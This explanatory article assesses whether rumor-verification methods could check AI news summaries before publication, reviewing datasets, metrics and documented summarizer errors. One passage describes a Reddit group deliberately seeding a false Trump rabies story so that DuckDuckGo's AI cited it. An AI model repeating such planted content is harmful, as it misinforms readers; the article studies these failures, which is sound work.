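# Can Automated Rumor Verification Oversee AI News Summaries?

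## Rumors, AI news summaries and checking before publication

Automated rumor verification is a field within natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its researchers build programs that find unconfirmed claims on social media, sort people's responses to them and estimate whether they are true. The field developed around Twitter in the early 2010s, when posts from the scene of a shooting or an earthquake could appear before newspaper reports but might be wrong.

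Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it, are a newer source of quick news. Google places generated answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a company figure that more than two billion people see them. Public broadcasters have begun adding short generated summaries to their own articles. Such summaries can present an unconfirmed claim as fact. The older tools might catch these claims before readers see them, but they look for rumors, a word researchers use in a particular sense.

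### What counts as a rumor

*Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2018), the field's standard survey, defines a rumor as circulating information that nobody has yet verified when it is posted. It may turn out to be true or partly or wholly false, or it may stay unresolved. A claim counts as unverified if it lacks supporting evidence, or if no authority or credible witness has confirmed it. In everyday speech "rumor" usually means something untrue, and the survey notes that some papers mistakenly use the word that way too.

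Two cases from November 2014 show why the distinction matters. One rumor was that the art museum in Bern would accept a collection of modernist masterpieces from the son of a Nazi-era art dealer. Another was that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto that night, and some people queued at the venue. The museum did accept the collection, but the concert never happened. Both claims were unverified while they circulated, so a program that detects rumors should have flagged both. An editor who blocked every rumor would therefore block a good deal of accurate news.

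The survey also separates rumors by age. A long-standing rumor, such as the claim that Barack Obama is Muslim, is known in advance, so a program can learn from years of earlier argument about it. A rumor that emerges during breaking news brings names and vocabulary that were not in the program's training data. News summaries can contain either kind, but breaking news leaves much less time and information for checking.

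### The four steps of a rumor system

Zubiaga and colleagues describe a complete system as a pipeline of rumor detection, tracking, stance classification and veracity prediction. An invented example shows what each step does. A ferry runs aground outside a small port one evening, and the coastguard confirms it within minutes. Soon afterwards, someone on the quay posts that police have arrested the captain for drinking.

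Rumor detection labels each post about the ferry as a rumor or a non-rumor. The grounding is a non-rumor because the coastguard has confirmed it. The arrest is a rumor, but that label doesn't indicate whether police have arrested anybody.

Rumor tracking starts from the arrest claim, or from keywords such as "captain" and "arrested", and gathers other posts about the claim. It has to discard posts that only seem related, such as one about the captain of the local football team.

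Stance classification then labels each post's stance toward the claim. A reply from someone who also saw the handcuffs supports it. A reply saying that the man in the police car was a passenger denies it. "Who confirmed this?" is a query, and "hope everyone got off safely" is a comment, because it doesn't help establish whether the claim is true.

Veracity prediction labels the rumor true, false or unverified. It uses the collected posts, usually with their stance labels and sometimes with news reports or databases. At nine o'clock, there are a few supporting replies and a few denials, and the police have not commented, so the sensible output is "unverified". At midnight, the police announce that they interviewed the captain as a witness and sent him home. This new evidence should change the output to "false", even though the claim is the same.

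Developers can leave out some steps. Detection is unnecessary for a rumor that somebody has already identified, and a system that relies on experts or official sources can skip the stance step. Researchers have mostly studied the steps separately. Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) knew of no earlier work that tackled the whole pipeline when they wrote *All-in-one*. Scores for veracity prediction therefore often come from threads (a post together with its tree of replies) that journalists had already picked out as rumors. A working system would have to find the rumors itself, and mistakes in the early steps would carry through to the verdict.

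### How a news summary comes about, and where a check could sit

The simplest news summarizer turns one finished article into a few bullet points. Search summaries involve more stages. Google's guidance for website owners describes two techniques. In query fan-out, the model turns the user's question into several related searches and runs them at the same time. In retrieval-augmented generation, also called grounding, the search engine fetches relevant pages from its index and the model generates an answer from them, with links to supporting pages. Errors can occur when the search returns a false or outdated page, or when the model misstates what an accurate page says.

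Oversight here means a separate check that can stop or change the output. Neither a warning label without review nor a correction the next day would qualify. Some newsrooms already have human checks of this kind. In the "At a glance" pilot that the BBC announced in 2025, journalists generate a summary with a single approved prompt, then review and edit it before publication. According to the Reuters Institute's *How Norway's public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*, NRK tells readers that its journalists review generated summaries before they appear.

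Human review suits a website that publishes a limited number of articles, but it is hard to see how it could cover a search engine that composes answers on demand. An automatic version, a publication gate, would publish, reword or hold each summary, or send it to a person. In the ferry example, the gate might change "police arrested the captain" to "unconfirmed posts claim that police arrested the captain", or remove the sentence until the police make a statement. Google has a cruder control. Xu and colleagues report that it suppresses AI Overviews for some sensitive or rapidly evolving topics, though it does not publish the criteria. This control works on the topic of a query, whereas a gate that used rumor verification would have to work on individual claims.

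### Source fidelity and factual truth

In 2020 Ben Black, who runs the Welsh community news site Cwmbran Life, published an April Fools' story that Guinness World Records had recognized Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the number, added a fake quote from a resident, and marked the story as a prank the same afternoon. Five years later he searched for the story and found a Google AI Overview that presented the record as real information, according to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* (2025). The overview's wording, that Cwmbran "reportedly" had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts, was accurate as an account of what was on the web, but the record did not exist.

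A summary has source fidelity if it matches its sources, but it is factually true only if the events it describes happened. A check on fidelity alone would have passed the roundabout claim. A check against other web pages might have passed it too, because a national news site had picked up the story and a learner-driver site had repeated it, so three pages with one origin could have looked like independent agreement.

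Google said in its 2024 post *AI Overviews* that the feature was built to "only show information that is backed up by top web results". The roundabout claim arguably met this standard of fidelity.

A summary can also be true but unfaithful to its source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. The BBC journalist who wrote the original summary had also added it. Another model called the candidate "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". A strict fidelity check rejects both models' additions, while a truth check rejects only the second.

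Maynez and colleagues call any content that the source does not support a hallucination. A hallucination is intrinsic if the model misused material from the source and extrinsic if it added something from outside. They found no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may contain correct outside information, but they thought it may if the summary is better as a result and still factual.

The method used to check accuracy can change which summaries score best. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of human and model summaries twice, once with web evidence and once with the source document alone. On a set of science news summaries, the source-only method lowered human writers' scores relative to the models, largely because the humans had added legitimate background, and their scores recovered when checkers could consult the web. The two methods gave consistent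 results on the other four collections, so the problem seems to depend on how much background a good summary needs.

Even with better sources, AI news summaries would still need to be checked against them. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the cited pages, and that this had little to do with the quality of those pages.

Rumor verification mainly concerns factual truth, since veracity prediction assesses whether a claim is true, not whether it matches a source document. Rumor detection is also relevant to a summary's fidelity to its sources. If every source describes the ferry captain's arrest as unconfirmed and the summary omits that word, the summary is unfaithful, even if the police later confirm the arrest.

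### PHEME and RumourEval

Most of the evidence on how well these systems work comes from two related collections of social media threads. One, PHEME, is named after the European research project behind it. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team built it from Twitter posts about nine news events. Five were breaking stories: the Ferguson unrest, the Ottawa shooting, the Sydney siege, the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. The other four centered on particular rumors, including the Bern and Toronto stories and a hoax that the footballer Michael Essien had Ebola.

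Collection began when journalists on the team alerted the researchers to an event. The researchers kept only widely retweeted posts, setting the minimum as high as 100 retweets for the larger events. After the facts had settled, the journalists marked which posts introduced rumors, grouped those posts into stories and labeled each story true, false or unverified. Where they could, they also marked the post that resolved the story. Crowd workers labeled the stance of replies in a sample of 330 threads, a task that required less expertise.

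The veracity labels take skill to produce. A member of Kochkina's team with no training as a journalist labeled the stories from the five largest events, and those labels matched the journalists' only 60–65% of the time.

RumourEval was a public competition, held in 2017 and 2019, with one task for stance and one for veracity. The 2017 edition reused 297 PHEME threads for training and added 28 for testing (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, *SemEval-2017 Task 8*, 2017). In one thread, a post about the Sydney siege mentions ISIS flags in the café; one reply denies that they are ISIS flags and another asks how the author knows. The 2019 edition added tweets about natural disasters and discussions from the forum site Reddit, and took veracity labels for the new material from Snopes and similar fact-checking sites (Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues, *RumourEval 2019*, 2019). The organizers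 held no further editions, according to *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* (2024).

| | PHEME, extended version | RumourEval 2017 | RumourEval 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor threads | 2,402 | 325 | 446 |
| True | 1,067 | 145 | 185 |
| False | 638 | 74 | 138 |
| Unverified | 697 | 106 | 123 |
| Non-rumor threads | 4,023 | none | none |
| Platforms | Twitter | Twitter | Twitter and Reddit |

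The 2019 figures include the 2017 threads, most of which come from PHEME, so similar results on the two collections are weaker confirmation than they appear.

The totals for PHEME also hide large differences between events. In the extended version released by Kochkina and colleagues, 266 of the 284 Ferguson rumors are unverified, 222 of the 229 Prince rumors are false, and 329 of the 470 Ottawa rumors are true. A program could therefore guess many of the labels correctly just by recognizing the event. Researchers often guard against this by training on all but one event and testing on the one left out.

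Rumor verification is also harder to apply to AI news summaries because they have no replies. The rumors studied are mostly widely shared tweets from 2014 and 2015, which come with replies. A check before publication that relies on the stance of replies would first have to trace each claim in a summary back to a public conversation, if one exists.

### Precision, recall and macro-F1

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 rumors, 90 true and 10 false. A program that always answers "true" would be 90% accurate but useless as a check, because it would never stop a false report.

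Precision and recall expose the failure. For the label "false", precision is the share of the rumors labeled false that really are false. Recall is the share of all the false rumors that the program labels false. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so in a set of 10 false rumors and 90 true ones, the two groups count equally.

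A second program might catch 8 of the 10 false rumors but also label 16 true ones false. Its precision on "false" would be 8 out of 24, or 0.33, and its recall would be 0.80.

| | Always answers "true" | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 82% |
| False rumors caught | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| True rumors labeled false | 0 of 90 | 16 of 90 |
| F1 for "true" | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| F1 for "false" | 0 | 0.47 |
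| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The second program is less accurate but far more useful. An editor might still object that two out of three of its alarms are false.

The competition organizers ran into the same problem. In 2017, no veracity system beat a baseline that always gave the most common label. Gorrell and colleagues switched from accuracy to macro-F1 for 2019 because systems had been able to raise their accuracy by neglecting the rarer labels. Of the 81 test rumors that year, 40 were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have been right about half the time. The reported macro-F1 for the most-common-label baseline was 0.224, well below the 0.47 in the invented example, mainly because RumourEval has three labels and the example has two. Macro-F1 scores are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same labels.

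## How AI news summaries go wrong

The value of a publication gate depends on which errors it can stop. Four kinds cover most of the documented cases, and the ferry example gives a simple version of each:

- The summary repeats a false source. A website reports that police have arrested the captain, which is untrue, and the summary passes it on.
- The summary misstates a true source. A newspaper reports that police are interviewing the captain, and the summary turns the interview into an arrest.
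- The summary uses an outdated or different source. The police clear the captain at midnight, but the breakfast summary relies on an article from nine o'clock, or on one about another ferry.
- The summary loses a caveat or attribution. A newspaper writes that unconfirmed posts describe an arrest, and the summary mentions only the arrest.

### Repeating a false source

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-generated answer stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. A screenshot shows that the user had searched for "when did trump die of rabies", which already assumed the death.

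The story began as a joke on the Reddit forum r/poisonai, whose members invent falsehoods in the hope that AI models will absorb them. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that a favorite was the claim that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. A fake news site then ran an article based on the forum's posts, claiming that Vance had bitten Trump and infected him. The site seems to run largely on AI, according to Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that DuckDuckGo's summarizer, Search Assist, cited this article and an unrelated ABC News report. The company said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the result and promised updates.

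As with the Cwmbran roundabouts, a second page had copied the first and so looked like confirmation. A source fidelity check would have rejected the ABC citation but accepted the one to the fake article, because that article did report Trump's death.

False sources can also be much more mundane. Reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, were looking into a Texas businessman when they found a website for one of his companies, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. The company exists on paper. Its website listed storage hubs around the world and more than 850 employees, but the reporters could find no trace of the executives, and other websites listed its Texas phone numbers as those of a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. Somebody had made the site that year with an AI website builder that costs $2.99 a month. Google's AI Overview described the business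 as real and named it as a recent winner of an award that the site had claimed.

Google replied that there might be no high-quality page to find for such uncommon searches. A gate would face the same difficulty. No page contradicted the website, so a gate could have stopped the summary only by holding it for lack of independent support.

### Misstating a true source

Apple's notification summaries are the clearest case of this error and the closest to plain news summarization. The feature, which ran on recent iPhones, condensed a stack of alerts into a line or two without answering questions or searching the web.

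In December 2024, Apple's AI summary feature produced an alert under the BBC's name falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The same notification correctly summarized two other stories, about Syria and South Korea, the BBC (2024) reported. A few weeks earlier, the feature had apparently combined three New York Times articles into a notification that included the words "Netanyahu arrested", when the newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The BBC could not verify the screenshot of this notification, which a journalist had posted. Two more alerts with the BBC's logo falsely announced that Luke Littler had won a darts final before it was played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced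 Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

The BBC complained in December. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update that would make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics thought this was inadequate. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple switched the feature off for all news and entertainment apps after another error, involving a Washington Post story.

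Apple brought the feature back for all users in iOS 26, a later version of the iPhone's software. 9to5Mac reported that Apple appeared to have improved the underlying models and that news summaries now carried a label. Users who switch on news summaries see a warning, quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*, that "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines." So Apple ended up relying partly on labels, which leave readers to catch the errors.

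These cases do not show how often a stronger model would make the same mistakes. The software developer Willison (2024) understood that the summaries came from a model with three billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), small enough to run on the phone. The models behind chatbots and search summaries are generally far larger.

### Using an outdated or different source

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that was asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The question came from a BBC Hindi article that put the share at 7%. The chatbot instead found an English-language industry website with the widely circulated figure of 10–12%, and answered 10%.

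This answer is not clearly false. The two sources may have counted differently, and the chatbot roughly followed the page it found. The problem is that the chatbot switched sources with little or no sign to the user. The answer would probably have passed a fidelity check against the industry website, and a truth check would have found other pages that agreed with it.

AI sometimes confuses one event with another. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact documented a case in which ChatGPT matched a video from Glasgow to footage of a fire in Tel Aviv.

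### Losing a caveat or attribution

In June 2025 Radio France asked Google's Gemini, in French, whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini based much of its reply on a Radio France comedy segment and presented the jokes as reporting, without mentioning that the program was satire. The link it gave for the segment led to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC.

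Attribution can also be lost inside a newsroom. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation, though he had not used those words. The newspaper employs editors, so the case suggests that human review can miss such errors too.

AI may include a caveat but put it in the wrong place. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes how the chatbot Meta AI responded when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. A two-sentence summary of that answer could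 easily have kept the claim and dropped the warning.

### How often answers to news questions go wrong

In the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in late May and early June 2025. The broadcasters worked in 14 languages, and each asked the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible. Their journalists then rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context.

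A study of AI assistants' answers about the news found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and an issue of some sort in 81%. The press release, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), mentions more than 3,000 answers, but the percentages are based on the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The rest answered local questions that some broadcasters had added.

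The 45% figure covers answers with any significant problem, not just false ones. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and include answers with no source at all. Significant accuracy problems, the category closest to what a truth check would look for, affected 20%, and missing context affected 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, against 30–37% for the others, and without it the overall figure would be about 34%.

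Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU suggests that chatbots struggle with stories whose facts keep changing. These are also the stories in which rumors circulate.

The totals warrant some caution because the judges worked for publishers, who have an interest in how AI companies use their work, and because the chatbots were improving quickly. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37% in this one.

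*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, used a stricter test with less room for judgment. The researchers collected articles from six regional BBC services on each of 14 days in February 2026 and used a language model to turn them into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. Six chatbots with web search answered every question, usually within a day of the article's publication. The researchers later gave four of the chatbots altered questions that contained a false premise.

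| Chatbot | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, questions with a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested |

Multiple choice makes the task easier because the right answer is among the options. Suzgun and colleagues ran one day's questions in April both with and without the options, and had three language models grade the free responses. Without the options, accuracy fell by 16–17 percentage points on average and by 11–13 points for the best systems. If the same drop applied to the February scores, the two leaders would get roughly 82–85% right. Free-response accuracy is the better guide to summaries, since a summarizer has no options to choose from. But a summarizer can leave out a detail it is unsure of, while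 the chatbots had to answer the question they were given.

The team also sorted the 1,497 wrong multiple-choice answers by cause. In 38.8%, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a different source on the same theme, as with the Indian mariners. When a chatbot did find the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, against 89–91% for the other services. Stanford HAI reports that the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when answering Hindi questions.

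Retrieval failure falls outside the four kinds of error because there is no suitable source to repeat or misstate. It can occur in a search summary but not in a program that summarizes one finished article.

### Questions that assume something false

The Stanford team's false-premise test took four days of questions about US and Canadian news and changed one detail in each, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. The four chatbots' scores fell from 88–96% on ordinary questions under the same conditions to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the invented detail 64% of the time.

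A model could notice the false premise and still answer incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the altered details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% but answered 70% correctly, because its searches often found the right facts. A check that only looked for warning signs in a model's reasoning would therefore let through some bad answers and hold back some good ones.

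In July 2026 the American radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, ran a similar test with real propaganda. They took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

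The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time, a much better result than Stanford's, but the tasks differed. Only half of NPR's questions contained a false premise, and the narratives had spread widely enough for NewsGuard to publish or prepare fact checks. The Stanford team made up its false details, so a chatbot was unlikely to find a page that debunked them. Summaries of breaking news are probably closer to the Stanford test in this respect, because fact checks take time to write.

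NPR's test also cannot show how often these chatbots would cast doubt on accurate news, which matters for a gate. All 15 narratives were false, so a chatbot that rejected every surprising claim would have earned a perfect score.

### Summaries on search pages

NPR also looked at the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo place above their search results. These did worse than the chatbots. Overall, they debunked the false narratives more often than not, but they left a false narrative wholly unchallenged more often than the ordinary search results did. The chatbots did so less often than the search results. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

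The samples are small. Google displayed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, so Bing's poor result rests on at most 14 summaries. A Google spokesperson argued that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that people rarely type such queries. The second point seems a fair reason not to treat NPR's results as an everyday error rate. It is a weaker defense of the product, since false stories are where readers need a reliable summary. Microsoft, which owns Bing, no longer generates a summary for the failed queries that NPR sent it.

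NPR also cites a finding from Washington University in St. Louis that about 1 in 9 claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support, the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues reported. According to NPR, only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google responded that an Overview sometimes draws on several pages and can go beyond the user's question by running related searches.

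That response is somewhat persuasive. The figure measures source fidelity, so it could overestimate or underestimate false claims. The rabies answer had a citation that fully supported it.

ProPublica notes that The New York Times reported in April on an analysis that found AI Overviews accurate about nine times out of ten. Google said the analysis had "serious holes". The resulting error rate of about 1 in 10 is easy to confuse with the 1 in 9 from Xu and colleagues, but the analysis measured whether Overviews were accurate, while Xu and colleagues checked whether the cited pages supported each claim.

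| Test | What it tested | What counted as a failure | Errors it was best placed to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Answers to questions | A significant problem, in a journalist's view | All four kinds, mixed together |
| Suzgun and colleagues, 2026 | Answers to questions | A mismatch with the BBC article | Different or missing sources |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | Answers to questions and search summaries | No clear debunking of a false story | Repeated false sources |
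| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Search summaries | A claim without support in the cited pages | Misstated or missing sources |

The search summaries in these tests were responses to a query. None of the four tests covered short summaries of a single finished article, like those NRK and the BBC have tried. The Stanford result suggests that such summaries should be safer, because the model starts with the right article. But Apple's alerts show that a small model can still get a headline badly wrong.

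### What a rumor verifier could catch

Rumor verification depends on other people having discussed or reported a claim, so it is most likely to catch a false story that has already spread, such as the rabies story. Rumor detection should have flagged that story simply because no authority had confirmed that the president was dead. Relying on the replies would have been riskier, because members of r/poisonai play along with one another's inventions, and a stance classifier would have found a lot of support and very little denial. Probably nobody had discussed the Brownsville company's claims, and a system that searched for evidence could only have reported that they came from the company's own website.

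Rumor verification is poorly suited to catching summaries that misstate their source. "Netanyahu arrested" was not circulating as a rumor before Apple's model wrote it, so there was no thread to analyze. A verifier with access to current news might have detected that no outlet was reporting an arrest, but comparing the alert with the original headline would have been quicker and more reliable.

A rumor verifier might give false reassurance when a summary uses outdated or different sources. It would probably accept the claim that 10% of mariners are Indian, since that figure circulates widely. An old death toll is even harder to catch, because it was correct when reporters published it. To catch either error, a system would have to know which article the summary should be based on and when each report appeared, and a label of true, false or unverified doesn't include that information.

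Whether rumor verification helps with a lost caveat depends on what the summary left out. If a summary drops the word "unconfirmed", rumor detection can provide the information a gate needs to restore it. But a rumor verifier has little to work with when a summary omits that its source was a comedy program or turns a paraphrase into a quotation. Poilievre, for example, may well have held the views attributed to him, so only a check against his actual words would have exposed the error.

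None of the four tests sorted errors by whether a rumor verifier could catch them, so it is hard to estimate how many it could. In the Stanford study, more than 70% of the errors came from missing or different sources, and a rumor verifier would miss most of those. But that study took its questions from published BBC reports, so false sources and unconfirmed claims had less chance to cause errors than they would in the first hours after a shooting or an earthquake.

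## Detecting claims that are still unverified

A publication gate could use rumor detection to check whether anyone has confirmed a claim yet. Researchers have tried four main methods, which differ in how much social media activity they need before they produce a result.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What must already have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | A stream of posts and replies | Groups of posts about a disputed claim | Readers have questioned the claim in public |
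| Sequence model | Posts about one event, in order | "Rumor" or "non-rumor" for each post | Other people have posted about the event |
| Graph model | A post and its tree of replies or reposts | A label for the whole thread | People have replied or reposted |
| Prompted language model | A post, with or without replies | Yes or no, or a probability | Nothing beyond the post itself |

### Matching skeptical phrases

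In 2015 Zhe Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a method that uses readers' doubts to find possible rumors. They wrote five search patterns by hand. Three catch questions or signs of doubt, such as "is this true?", "really?" and "whaaat?!", and two catch corrections, such as "that is not true". The program collects matching posts and groups similar ones, treating each group as a candidate rumor.

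A rumor-detection program found 110 rumors in tweets about the Boston Marathon bombing, according to the University Record's *Rumor-detection software IDs disputed claims on Twitter*. Just over half of the candidates it flagged were real rumors, compared with a third in a sample of tweets from a quieter period. It also found rumors about three hours earlier than methods based on hashtags or trending topics, which were right less than 10% of the time.

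Zhao's team could not measure recall. *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter, 2016) tested the same patterns on 5,802 PHEME posts that journalists had already labeled. It counted a post as a rumor if at least one reply matched a pattern. This method found only 6.5% of the rumors. Its precision was 41%, not much better than the 34% expected from picking posts at random.

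The second test was harder than the first because it searched only the replies to each post, not the whole stream. People often don't question a rumor. During the Ferguson unrest, tweets stated that police had shot Michael Brown ten times. The media treated the number as unverified, but Twitter users didn't question it. The autopsy later found that he had been shot six times.

### Learning from earlier posts

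Zubiaga and colleagues built a model that does not need replies. It processes the posts about an event in the order they appeared, using each post's wording and punctuation and some facts about its author, such as the account's age. Sometimes the wording suggests that a claim is unverified, as in a tweet from Ferguson that said the police would "reportedly" name the officer later that day. But other tweets stated flatly that Brown had taken part in a robbery before the shooting, which was also a rumor at the time.

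The model is a conditional random field, which labels posts as a sequence. During training, it learns which features go with rumors and how likely a rumor is to follow another rumor or a confirmed report. It uses both to label each new post. The only earlier labels it has are its own, so one mistake can lead to more.

Tested on one unseen event at a time, the model had a precision of 0.667 and a recall of 0.556. A similar model that judged each post alone had a precision of 0.338, almost exactly the share of rumors in the data, so its flags were no better than random picks. The improvement came from using the sequence of posts.

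However, in all five events the model did worse on the first tenth of the posts, when a newsroom would need it most, than on the second. The test also used only widely retweeted posts, so a live system would have to wait for a post to spread or predict which posts would. A gate would also have to stay as strict after the first few hours, because although the researchers had expected rumors to cluster early, most of those in Ferguson came late.

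### Following the replies

Graph models use the shape of a conversation as well as its words. A standard example is Bi-GCN, which Bian, Xiao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks*. It treats a thread as a tree with the original post at the root. Each post starts as a list of numbers that records which of 5,000 words it contains, with extra weight for rarer words. The model then updates every post's numbers using those of its neighbors:

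new numbers = σ(A × old numbers × W)

Here A records who replied to whom, W holds weights learned in training, and σ replaces negative results with zero.

One network passes information down the tree, from a post to its replies, and a second passes it up. In the ferry thread, the first would combine the reply "Who confirmed this?" with the text of the arrest claim, and the second would add the reply's doubt to the claim. Each network makes two such updates. After each one, the model attaches the original post's numbers to every reply again, so that the claim still influences the result when the discussion is long. Finally, it averages the numbers across the thread, joins the results of the two networks and turns them into a probability for each label.

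These networks have nothing to pass along when a post has no replies or reposts. The amount of useful discussion also depends on the platform. *Beyond the "Truth"* (Casanova and Alvarez, 2026) reports that conversations on Truth Social, which Donald Trump's media company runs, only occasionally form deep threads with mixed opinions.

Anyone who adopts such a model also needs to check which labels it was trained on. Bian and colleagues used one collection from the Chinese site Weibo, where every thread is labeled either "true rumor" or "false rumor". Their two Twitter collections use the labels non-rumor, true, false and unverified. A model trained on the Weibo labels predicts whether a rumor is true, even though the paper's title calls the task "rumor detection". Developers could train the same network to detect unverified claims by using PHEME's rumor and non-rumor labels.

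### Asking a language model

The simplest method is to show a general-purpose language model a post and ask whether it is a rumor. This requires no special training and no wait for replies. *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (Zeng, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested this method using only the first post of each thread. On PHEME, GPT-4o mini had a macro-F1 of 0.604, Mistral 0.571 and Llama 3 0.457. With PHEME's mix of labels, a program that always answered "non-rumor" would score about 0.40.

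The models ranked differently on a Twitter collection drawn from a fact-checking site, where Llama 3, the worst on PHEME, did best and GPT-4o mini came last. GPT-4o mini's score on PHEME rose to 0.646 when a separate program set how many replies to wait for.

Language models seem to do better when they can compare a post with a list of known false claims. Casanova and Alvarez used a list about US elections from the government's cybersecurity agency. They removed most posts with simpler filters, then used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each remaining post matched a claim on the list, with a second prompt to check whether it was certain. In a sample, a human annotator agreed with the flag on 89.2% of 250 flagged posts and found no rumors among 250 unflagged ones.

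The sample of 250 unflagged posts contained no rumors, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the system had flagged only 0.66% of all posts. Even if it had missed as many rumors as it found, a sample of that size would contain none about one time in five. A gate could still use this approach to catch old falsehoods about mail-in ballots, but not a claim that first appeared an hour ago, because no list would include it yet.

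### What a flag was worth in five news events

In *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction*, Tao, Wang and Jiang (2026) tested plain prompts on threads from PHEME's five breaking news events. They used DeepSeek-V3 as their main model and repeated the test with Qwen-Plus. They reported the shares of rumors and non-rumors that each model identified correctly.

The likelihood ratio is the share of rumors flagged divided by the share of non-rumors flagged. A ratio of 1 means that a flag carries no information, and a ratio above 1 means that a flag raises the probability that a claim is a rumor.

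| Event | DeepSeek-V3: rumors found | Non-rumors recognized | Likelihood ratio | Qwen-Plus: rumors found | Non-rumors recognized | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo | 15.5% | 83.2% | 0.9 | 92.3% | 21.8% | 1.2 |
| Ferguson | 41.6% | 89.8% | 4.1 | 88.7% | 34.5% | 1.4 |
| Germanwings | 23.1% | 91.8% | 2.8 | 94.1% | 19.2% | 1.2 |
| Ottawa | 16.8% | 87.6% | 1.4 | 90.6% | 26.7% | 1.2 |
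| Sydney | 33.1% | 78.3% | 1.5 | 86.9% | 31.4% | 1.3 |

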